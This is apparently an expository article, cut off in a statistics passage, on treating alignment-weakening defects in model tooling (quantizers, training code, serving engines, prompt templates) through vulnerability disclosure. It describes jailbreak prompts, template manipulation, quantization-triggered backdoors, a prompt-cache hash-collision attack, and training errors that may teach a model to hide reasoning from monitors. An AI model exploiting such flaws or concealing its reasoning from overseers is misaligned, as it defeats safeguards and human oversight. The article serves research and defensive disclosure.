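# Vulnerability disclosure and severity scoring for alignment failures in model tooling

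## Software vulnerability handling and the tools around a model

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that other software must load before the model can run. This software, called the model tooling, consists of the libraries that train the model, the programs that compress and convert its files, the template that formats each prompt and the engine that computes the answers. A defect in any of these can change how the model behaves. The model may begin to answer dangerous requests that its developer trained it to refuse, even with no attacker involved and no change that a user would notice.

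Software security has an established process for handling defects. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a defect tells the people who can fix it before telling the public, and a public catalog gives the defect a standard reference number. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, called the reporting of AI harms ad hoc by comparison and proposed adapting the security process to it. They argued that the process would need substantial changes because models differ from ordinary software in how they fail and how they are repaired.

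### An ordinary bug, from report to update

Ollama is an open-source program that runs language models on a person's own machine. Versions before a recent patch contained a memory error. When given a malformed model file, Ollama could read past the end of the block of memory that held the file's data. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from the security company that found the error, reports that an attacker needed three requests and no password, and that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a copy of the company's research post, explains that the leaked memory could include users' prompts and the server's environment variables, which often hold passwords. The error is unrelated to how any model behaves, so it is a fair example of the flaws the security routine was built to handle.

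*Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, names five roles. The finder discovers the problem and the reporter tells the vendor, though one person often does both. The vendor creates or maintains the product; for open-source software, this is a maintainer, sometimes a volunteer. The deployer has to install the remedy, and for a program like Ollama the deployer is the user. A coordinator helps when the others cannot manage alone. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides their work into phases adapted from an international standard. The sequence has seven steps, counting from the first report and treating the identifier and the severity score as separate steps.

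1. The finder reports the bug privately. Details of an unfixed bug can serve as "a blueprint for attackers", in the words of GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*, a guide from the code-hosting site, so the maintainer gets a head start. The agreed period of secrecy is the embargo. It has limits: GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* accepts that a finder may go public if the maintainers never answer or ask for too long a wait. Some organizations also run a bug bounty, a program that pays finders for valid reports. Where none exists, GitHub advises finders not to expect money.

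2. The maintainer confirms the bug. This means reproducing it, working out its impact and deciding how urgent it is next to everything else in the queue. GitHub recommends keeping the finder involved, since the finder has probably tried scenarios that the maintainer has not thought of. If the report went to a coordinator, the coordinator checks it too.

3. A numbering authority reserves an identifier. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, which MITRE, a US nonprofit, has maintained since 1999 with government sponsorship, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US standards agency. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organization that may assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* offers the service to public projects on its site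 that no other CNA covers, and MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort. A reserved ID lets the parties refer to the bug by number while its details stay private. For the Ollama bug, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) shows that a CNA named Echo reserved the ID on April 30, 2026 and published the record on May 4.

4. The CNA or another analyst scores the severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, into a number from 0 to 10. Users with hundreds of unpatched bugs can then start with the worst. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, gives the Ollama bug 9.1 under version 3.1 of the system and 8.8 under version 4.0. The US National Vulnerability Database used to add its own score to every record. NIST (2026), which runs the database, ended that in April 2026 for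 records that arrive with a score, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts also label the kind of mistake, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The Ollama bug is an instance of CWE-125, the entry for reading out of bounds.

5. The maintainer writes and tests a fix. On GitHub this can happen in a temporary private copy of the code, where the finder can check that the repair works. Ideally the result is a patch. Failing that, it may be a workaround, such as a setting that users should switch off.

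6. The parties publish an advisory. It tells users which versions have the bug and which version is safe, and it usually credits the finder. GitHub suggests waiting if a fix is imminent. If nobody plans a fix, the advisory should admit it and describe what users can do to protect themselves.

7. Users update. GitHub may send automatic alerts to projects that depend on the faulty package, but neither MITRE nor the CNAs patch anything. CERT/CC gives this last phase to the deployer alone. Until the owner of each exposed server acts, the previous six steps have made that server no safer, and publication may have made it less safe.

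In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. A maintainer can request an ID while still writing the fix, and analysts may change the score after publication as they learn more.

### From training to a user's screen

Ollama comes near the end of a chain of tools that starts with training libraries, usually PyTorch with more specialized libraries on top. The model first learns to predict text, and then the developer trains it further on examples and feedback that show how it should behave, including what it should decline. The library handles details that the developer may never inspect, such as which words of an example conversation the model should learn to imitate. Training produces the weights file, which commonly stores each number in 16 bits.

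At that precision a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, more than many home graphics cards can hold. A quantizer shrinks it by storing each weight less precisely. In the simplest method, the program takes a small block of weights, picks one scale $s$ for the whole block, and replaces each weight $w$ with a whole number:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the approximate weight that the model will use. Four bits allow only 16 values of $q$, and the file drops to about 4 gigabytes plus the scales. Within the range that $s$ covers, no weight moves by more than $s/2$. But $s$ has to be big enough for the largest weight in the block, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in the block. More elaborate quantizers take sample text that someone has to choose, run it through the model, and use the rounding that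 changes the model's outputs least on that text.

The next tool is the file converter, which is needed because different programs read different formats. Developers often publish weights in safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Cattell and colleagues cite it as a response to a field that often prioritizes reproducible experiments over secure code. Ollama uses another format, GGUF, which packs the weights, vocabulary and settings into one file. The memory error was in the code that reads GGUF files. A converter has to rename and sometimes rearrange the blocks of weights, and carry over every setting.

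The prompt template is small by comparison, often a few dozen lines. It turns a chat into one continuous text, with markers for where the operator's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. The model learned its behavior, including refusals, from text in a particular layout. If a template leaves out a marker or drops the operator's instructions, the model will usually still write fluent answers, so the mistake is easy to miss.

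The last component is the serving engine. Ollama is common on personal machines and vLLM in data centers. The engine loads the weights, applies the template, splits the text into short pieces called tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Its settings control, among other things, how random each pick is. An app then shows the user the answer.

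Before release, the developer tested a particular combination of weights, precision, template and settings, called the reference configuration. A company that offers its model only as an online service runs the whole chain, so it can control the combination. It can't do this when the weights are openly published, because one person may quantize the model and upload the result, another may write a new template for it, and the user may download a file that is several changes removed from anything the developer tested.

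### Alignment as a match with published intent

Researchers use "alignment" in several senses. In the narrow sense that suits software defects, a model is aligned to the extent that its behavior matches what its developer has published about how it should behave. Cattell and colleagues propose taking the developer's intent from the model card, a standard document that describes a model and its intended uses. A reporter and a maintainer can both accept this definition without first agreeing on ethics, because it does not depend on whether the developer's intent is good. If a developer publishes a model meant to answer every question, then answering a dangerous one is not an alignment failure under this definition.

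Refusal of dangerous requests is the simplest behavior to measure this way. A tester collects $N$ requests that the model should decline under the developer's policy, counts the number $R$ it declines, and computes the refusal rate $R/N$ twice, once in the reference configuration and once with the suspect tool in place. Suppose the model declines 194 of 200 requests in the first case and 170 in the second. The refusal rate falls from 97% to 85%, so the apparent damage is 12 percentage points. The measure is crude because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score, and a loss of honesty or of care with private data needs other tests. But most people can tell a refusal from an answer, while most other behaviors developers want from their models are harder to recognize.

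### Vulnerability, flaw and incident

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to read what should be secret (confidentiality), alter what should stay intact (integrity) or stop the system from working (availability). The Ollama memory error is a vulnerability under this definition.

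Cattell and colleagues introduced the term "flaw" for unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. A flaw need not involve an attacker. In their example, a developer claims that its model treats demographic groups without bias, and an independent auditor agrees. Someone later finds a bias against a group that the auditor did not examine. People in that group need to know about the bias, and the developer needs a chance to fix it.

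An incident is an event in which an AI system does harm or nearly does. For example, a person might ask a model on a home computer about mixing cleaning products, get a recipe that the developer's own version would have refused to give, and breathe in the gas. The flaw responsible may have been in a template for months beforehand and will still be there after the person recovers, so the incident and the flaw need separate records.

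A defect in model tooling that weakens alignment is hard to classify under these terms. Cattell and colleagues treat security bugs in the components around a model, such as those in PyTorch and TensorFlow, as ordinary vulnerabilities, which a finder should report to the component's CNA. A faulty quantizer is such a component, but its defect changes the model's behavior, possibly without leaking data or giving an intruder access.

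### Four assumptions behind the sequence

The seven steps assume that there is an attacker. CERT/CC describes harm reduction as a balance between letting defenders act and giving attackers an advantage. An embargo leaves users uninformed for a while in the hope of keeping attackers uninformed too. If a flaw makes a model worse for everyone who uses it in the ordinary way, the harm continues during the embargo, and there may be no attacker to withhold the information from. Secrecy can still be useful for some model flaws, because a person who wants dangerous instructions could learn from a disclosure which copy of a model gives them out.

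They also assume that the defect is discrete. A version of Ollama either has the memory error or doesn't, so a CVE record can list the affected products and versions. Cattell and colleagues point out that models often lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Users also expect models to make some mistakes, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a defect. Defects are even harder to define in quantized models, because quantization loses information by design. Nearly every 4-bit copy departs somewhat from the original, and someone has to decide how much departure counts as a defect.

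A private report to the maintainer makes sense if one party can fix the problem. The behavior of a downloaded model may depend on the model's developer, the quantizer's developer, the person who uploaded the compressed file and the maintainers of the serving engine, and each can plausibly blame another. Cattell and colleagues add that fixing a model's misbehavior may require retraining it or changing its architecture, which the maintainer of a file converter cannot do. In software security, a coordinator can handle problems that involve many parties, but that role is optional in CERT/CC's scheme.

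Finally, users have to be able to install the fix. The owner of an Ollama server can remove the memory error by downloading a new version. But repairing a quantizer affects only models compressed with it afterward. Existing compressed models stay the same until someone remakes them and users download several gigabytes again, and GitHub does not alert those users because its alerts cover software packages, not files of weights. People who use a model through an online service cannot install a fix themselves. Cattell and colleagues note that these users generally cannot see which version they are using, and that outsiders can no longer reproduce the problem once the provider has repaired it.

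## How libraries, compression and serving software weaken alignment

Most documented cases involve the code that trains a model, the programs that compress it or the software that serves it. When training code goes wrong, the developer can usually identify the mistake but may not know how it affected the model. Several researchers have found that models refuse requests less often after compression, even when the compression software works as its programmers intended.

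### Training code

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI. People chose which samples of text from the language model GPT-2 they preferred, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. Its prediction served as the reward, a number that training pushed GPT-2 to raise. During one run, reorganizing the code flipped the reward's sign, so training pushed GPT-2 toward the text people liked least. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to anything sexually explicit, so GPT-2 soon produced only sexually explicit text.

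A flipped reward would usually turn a model's output into gibberish. But the same mistake also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from ordinary text, so OpenAI reported that the model stayed fluent while producing the worst content it could. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it finished. The model was an experiment, so they could discard it. They suggested letting anyone rating the text halt a run that had gone wrong, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

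In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a less visible error. Models like this one write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. They also learn by reinforcement, in which the model attempts a task (an episode), reward code scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Apart from some filtering of data from older models, Anthropic meant to keep the reasoning out of the scoring. A technical error passed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of episodes. These episodes came from tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

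Researchers read a model's reasoning partly to catch it planning something its developer would not want. If training scores the reasoning, the model may learn to write what scores well and leave the rest out, which would make the reasoning worse evidence. Anthropic could not say whether this had happened, but considered it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the steps down.

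The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the safety report for Claude Opus 4.7, says it affected 7.8% of that model's episodes. In May 2026, Anthropic put the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 at roughly 0.1%. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports a separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of its training.

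Redwood Research guessed that many teams had been building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It proposed that someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If a fraction $p$ of episodes is faulty, the chance that $n$ random samples include at least one faulty episode is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.08$ and $n = 100$, the chance is over 99.9%. At the Opus 4.8 rate of 0.1% it is about 10%, and for an error in 0.01% of episodes it is about 1%. Reading samples therefore works well only for common errors, and only if the reader knows that the reasoning should not be there. Redwood Research also suggested an automatic test that can cover far more episodes. An engineer changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and runs the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation,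 the reward code is using the reasoning.

Correcting the code protects the next model, but a model that has already learned from the faulty rewards keeps what it learned. Redwood Research warned that a successor could partly inherit the habit if a developer used the older model's reasoning to start its training. The size of the damage is still uncertain, and one of the critique's contributors doubted that these errors were the main pressure on how Claude models write their reasoning.

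### Rounding to four bits

Nothing has to go wrong in a quantizer for it to change a model's behavior. Take a block of four weights, the largest of which is 0.70. Four bits can store the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so a scale of $s = 0.10$ covers the block. Rounding with that scale gives these values:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Number stored | Weight the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
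| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

A model computes mostly by multiplying weights by incoming numbers and adding the products. Suppose these four weights produce the score for opening a reply with a refusal, a dangerous request produces the incoming numbers 1, 2, 1 and 3, and opening with "Sure" scores 1.25. The original weights give the refusal a score of 1.32, so the model refuses, but rounding lowers that score to 1.20, so the model complies. For a request that produced the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 0, rounding would instead raise the refusal's score from 0.77 to 0.80.

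A real model adds up thousands of products at each step, and many of the rounding errors cancel. When one option is well ahead, rounding doesn't change which one the model picks, but it can when two options are close. This helps explain how refusals can fall while average quality holds. Quality scores average over many words and answers. Most of those word choices aren't close, and a different word often leaves an answer just as good. Earlier work cited in Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. If one of those tokens changes, the model may go on to answer the whole request.

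Programmers also design quantizers to preserve a model's general usefulness. A method that checks its rounding against sample text protects the model's behavior on that text. If the sample contains no dangerous requests, the method does not directly protect refusals.

More bits make the errors smaller. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, so the largest possible error in the same block drops from 0.05 to less than 0.003.

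### Refusals in compressed models

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, with four methods at 4 and 8 bits. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful instructions that a model carries out. The original Llama model's rate was 0.3%. After 4-bit compression with harmless sample data, it rose to 16.9%, 18.5% and 42.3% with three of the methods. These compressed copies scored between 6.40 and 6.71 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, while the original scored 6.65.

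Rounding alone probably does not explain those increases. All three methods also train the model further, here on ten examples. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are much smaller, the rates were almost as high, at 15.1%, 17.1% and 41.7%. The choice of examples did more damage than the loss of precision. When the ten examples contained harmful instructions with harmful answers, the 4-bit rates rose above 70%.

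The remaining method, AWQ, involves no further training. Chen and colleagues tested it with more random word choice. In that test, the original Llama model carried out 29.8% of the instructions, the 8-bit copy 39.1% and the 4-bit copy 42.4%. Compression to 4 bits therefore added about 13 percentage points, and comparing the 4-bit result with the 0.3% figure would greatly overstate the effect. The rise at 8 bits is hard to explain, since later work on other models found hardly any change at that precision.

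Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested an assumption developers may make, that a compressed model that keeps its quality also keeps its safety. The study covered 45 compressed copies of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. Nine copies met both conditions. In the worst of them, a copy of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights, the quality score rose by 8 points and refusals fell by 68.

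The results differed sharply by format. In the table, names that begin with Q are GGUF formats, and the first digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ, here at 4 bits, use sample text to choose their rounding. The last column gives the largest change in refusals in either direction, in percentage points, as judged by an AI model. By this measure, the losses in the worst copies were smaller than by the direct count behind the 68-point figure.

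| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M and AWQ store weights at a similar precision, but the largest change was about twenty times as big for AWQ. Kadadekar still declined to call Q4_K_M safe in general, because one of its six copies failed the study's wider checks. Every copy classified as dangerous kept that classification after a second AI judge relabeled 11,470 answers, although no person checked the labels.

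Kadadekar also noticed that as the copies refused less often, they tended to drop their stock opening phrases, begin refusals in more varied ways and write longer refusal-like text. A score built from these signs flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and left 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the score on the same copies, so it needs to be recalibrated before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

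Kaya's study found that 4-bit rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights in two ways. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and had the model continue. An AI judge found that the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own labels put the increase at 19 points, with a wide margin of error.

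The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a request in text meant to get it past a model's refusals, and let the models begin their own replies. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it does not seem to have become better at recognizing harmful ones. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

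Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this. If $W$ is a table of original weights and $\hat{W}$ is its rounded version, the rounding error is

$$E = \hat{W} - W$$

Kaya built copies of the two affected models with the errors shuffled, replaced by random noise of the same size, or reversed, which gives $W - E$. The shuffled and random errors moved behavior in both directions, and their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the errors tended to reverse the change in behavior, and doubling them made the change larger. This suggests that the pattern of errors matters more than their size. However, the test was coarse, with only six shuffled or random copies per model, and in Llama the shuffled errors produced, on average, nearly half the change that the real errors did.

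Kaya also halved the real errors. The resulting copy of Llama complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often than the original. The probability it assigned to the original model's ordinary answers barely changed, and a standard quality check would probably not detect the difference.

Many compressed models hardly change. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests, and Q4_K_M changed neither of the two models Kaya tried it on. In Kadadekar's study, the GGUF formats with 5 or more bits changed refusals by less than 3 points. Kaya also cites an audit of 66 compressed copies in which no method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes earlier work in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. A report that "4-bit quantization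 weakens refusals" would therefore be too broad for a maintainer to act on. A report has to name the model, the method and its version, and preferably the exact file.

Researchers have so far had little success finding an internal measurement that could replace direct tests of a model's refusals. One candidate is the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanies refusing. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in every compressed copy examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya found that some copies shifted along it without changing their behavior. Until someone finds a better indicator, the dependable test is to send each copy the same dangerous requests as the original.

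Compression can also undo the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model. A developer who has to remove private or copyrighted material may use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase that material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models trained with unlearning methods designed to protect their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. At 8 bits, the models behaved much as they did at full precision.

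To see why, suppose unlearning moves one of the four weights above from 0.31 to 0.27. Both values round to 0.30 at 4 bits, so quantization erases the change. At 8 bits the two values stay distinct. Methods that protect usefulness tend to make small changes to the weights, which are the kind that rounding removes.

Kaya recommends using an 8-bit copy if there is enough memory. Another option is to try a different 4-bit method and test the result. Chen and colleagues proposed a repair, also called Q-resafe, that uses the original model to build a training set and then adjusts only the compressed weights that matter most for safety. They reported that it made compressed models as safe as the originals again. *Q-realign* (2026) chooses compression settings that also restore safety a model lost during fine-tuning.

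### Serving software

On July 8, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. In a post on X four days later, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, not the underlying language model. According to xAI, the update put old instructions back into Grok's prompt. One told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then echoed extremist posts. xAI said its engineers found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions. The update was live for about 16 hours before the company removed it.

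This may be the clearest public case of serving code making a model abusive while its weights stayed the same, but the only evidence is xAI's own account, and nobody outside the company can run the code as it was that day. Two days before the posts, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It is therefore uncertain how much of the behavior came from the upstream code and how much from instructions xAI chose deliberately.

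Some serving faults are much harder to notice. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. A faulty server configuration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer, so an English question might get a reply containing Thai or Chinese characters. A change in how servers picked the next token also exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This bug occasionally made the servers discard the most likely token.

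These bugs reduced the quality of answers and, as far as Anthropic reported, did not affect alignment. But its tests missed them for reasons that also apply to alignment. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final answer may not detect the bug. The bugs appeared at different rates on different hardware, which made users' complaints seem inconsistent, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty configuration and replaced the approximate method of picking tokens with an exact one. It also planned to run its quality tests continuously on the systems customers were using. A bug that removed refusals might stay hidden for longer, because users who receive the dangerous content they asked for have little reason to report it, unlike users who find Thai characters in their code.

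The serving engine vLLM had a flaw that let one user's prompt interfere with another's answer. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an operator's instructions, so vLLM stores the results of processing that text and reuses them. It looks them up by a hash, a number calculated from the text. If two different texts had the same hash, vLLM would reuse results that belonged to the wrong one. Such collisions are normally too rare to matter, but vLLM relied on Python's built-in hash function, and a change in Python 3.12 made part of the calculation predictable. An attacker who knew which prompts were in use could try to construct another prompt with the same hash.

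The maintainers published the flaw as CVE-2025-25183, which has a low severity score, and fixed it in version 0.7.2. In their advisory, they warn that it can interfere with later responses, but they do not discuss alignment. In principle, a collision could replace an operator's safety instructions with other text, so the model would answer without them. An ordinary test of refusals would almost never reveal this, because the fault appears only when two particular prompts collide.

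A wrong prompt template, by contrast, affects every conversation. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that when a prompt departed from the expected layout, eight well-known chat models could give answers they had been trained to withhold. They changed the layout on purpose, but a faulty template can cause a similar departure by mistake, for people who don't know a template exists. Kaya's first test suggests one way this could matter. If a template puts text on the model's side of the conversation, the model treats it as the start of its own reply and may continue it.

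Even a correct template can make two runs differ. The Llama-3.2-3B template inserts a date, and Kaya had to hold that date constant so that repeated tests would use identical prompts. A tester can find a template fault by printing the exact tokens that reach the model and comparing them with those the developer's own template produces. Correcting the template text is usually quick, but GGUF files often contain a copy of the template, so each file made with the faulty version also needs correcting.

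### Accident, negligence and malice

A flaw is accidental if the people responsible neither wanted it nor had good reason to expect it. The flipped reward at OpenAI was accidental, as was much of the early harm from quantization. People who ran a quantizer with its default settings got a pattern of errors that nobody had chosen and few knew to look for.

Negligence means skipping a check that one had reason to make. Whether someone had reason depends on what people knew at the time, so the same act can be an accident one year and negligent a few years later. A hobbyist who uploaded a 4-bit model in 2022 without testing its refusals had little reason to think the test was needed. A company that now relies on quality scores to sell a compressed model has less excuse, because Kadadekar and Chen and colleagues have shown what those scores can miss.

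Anthropic's training errors are harder to classify. Redwood Research argued that the company should have reworked its process after the first, smaller exposure of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and estimated that a reasonably reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also acknowledged that keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority for Anthropic, whose safety case did not depend much on it. Anthropic also published the errors itself, and if developers expect to be accused of negligence each time they report a mistake, they have a reason to report fewer.

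A malicious failure requires someone who wants the model to misbehave. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can plant harmful behavior that stays hidden at full precision and appears only after quantization. Attackers can also exploit accidental flaws. vLLM's maintainers did not intend their hashes to be predictable, but only an attacker would look for prompts that collide.

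An investigator can rarely tell from the symptoms which of these causes is responsible. If a 4-bit model refuses 12 percentage points less often than the original, the reason may be unlucky rounding, sample data that nobody read, or sabotage. To tell them apart, the investigator needs to know which version of the quantizer produced the file, what data it used and who changed the settings. People who upload compressed models often leave out these details.

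## Confirming that the tool caused the change

When a compressed model answers requests it used to refuse, the compression tool may not be the cause. The prompt template or the randomness setting may have changed at the same time, or the user may have tried an unusual set of requests. If the user reports only the missing refusals, the maintainer has to check for these other causes before looking at any code. If the model is openly published, the user can do most of this checking before reporting the problem.

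A hypothetical quantization library stores weights at 4 bits with one scale for every 32 weights, until version 2.4 changes the default to one scale for every 128. Compressed files shrink by about 8% because they contain fewer scales, but the rounding is often coarser. A reporter compresses a popular chat model with version 2.4 and sends the same 500 dangerous requests to the original and the compressed copy. The original refuses 480 and the copy refuses 430.

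### Fixing the reference configuration

The original model is a fair comparison only if the reporter runs it as its developer did. The reporter should record the exact weights file and its precision, the template, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the sampling settings, the length limit on answers, and the engine and hardware. Some developers publish much of this. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post from the makers of the Kimi models, lists benchmark scores with the settings behind each one, including the temperature (which controls how random each choice of token is), so that people who run the model elsewhere can compare. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes an automatic check that a service running Kimi K2 rejects wrong values for such settings, because a service that silently accepts them may give worse answers.

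Differences in sampling settings can easily produce a false alarm. Chen and colleagues' uncompressed Llama model carried out far more harmful instructions when tested with more random word choice. A reporter who used that setting only for the compressed copy would therefore find a large difference from the original even if compression had changed nothing.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, makes results more consistent. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a single answer matched the majority of the five for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1. But Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because it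 also changes the behavior under test. Suppose the original model refuses a borderline request 60% of the time at its usual temperature, and the first token decides the outcome. At temperature zero, it always refuses. If compression lowered the usual refusal rate to 52%, a test at zero would show no change, but if compression lowered it to 48%, the same test would show that the model never refuses. The reporter should therefore measure the drop at the settings people use, and can add a run at temperature zero, which the maintainer will find easier to reproduce.

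A changed system prompt is another common reason for wrongly blaming the tool, since an app update can add instructions without the user's knowledge. Other parts of a system may be just as hard to see. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. During the event, the organizers discovered that they had connected the two models more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard flagged a request or answer, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reports reflected this connection, which participants could not see.

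If a model can reason before it answers, the configuration should also include the reasoning setting. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained such a model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Reasoning could hide a quantization flaw in the same way, although Kaplan tested training data, not compression.

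### Changing one component at a time

Next, the reporter replaces the weights and keeps everything else the same. This is harder if the compressed format runs in a different engine from the original. Kaya dealt with this by also converting the original models to 16-bit GGUF, which gave the 4-bit GGUF copies a reference in the same engine.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where swapping the inference engine pointed to a bug in one engine, vLLM, although the quantizer had looked responsible. In vLLM, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 57.2% on a set of benchmarks, while a 4-bit copy scored 17.7%. The loss was much less severe when the researchers spot-checked the same copy in another engine, Transformers. The debugging guide for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, also uses Transformers as the reference.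 It starts from whole-benchmark scores and then examines the individual prompts where the answers deviate.

Sometimes the only good reference is the developer's own online service. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer trying to get Kimi K2 to call other software correctly through vLLM used the developer's service as the standard because it had made thousands of these calls without a formatting error. This comparison is weaker than one between two local copies because an outsider cannot inspect the service or hold its version fixed.

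Controls that should show no change are also useful. An 8-bit copy made with the same library passes through nearly the same code, but its rounding errors are tiny. If it loses refusals too, the cause is probably something both copies share, such as the template. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used speculative decoding as a control. A small model proposes tokens, and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the standard rule, each answer is as likely as if the full model had written it alone, so any real difference in quality must come from a mistake in the test software. The control exposed two such mistakes during development.

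### Comparing the answers in pairs

Because both models received the same requests, the reporter can sort the 500 results into four groups:

| | Copy refuses | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 425 | 55 |
| **Original answers** | 5 | 15 |

The drop is $(55-5)/500$, or 10 percentage points. Let $n$ be the number of requests, $b$ the number that only the original refuses and $c$ the number that only the copy refuses. The standard error, a measure of how much the drop would vary from one sample of requests to another, is

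$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.01}{500}}\approx 0.0148$$

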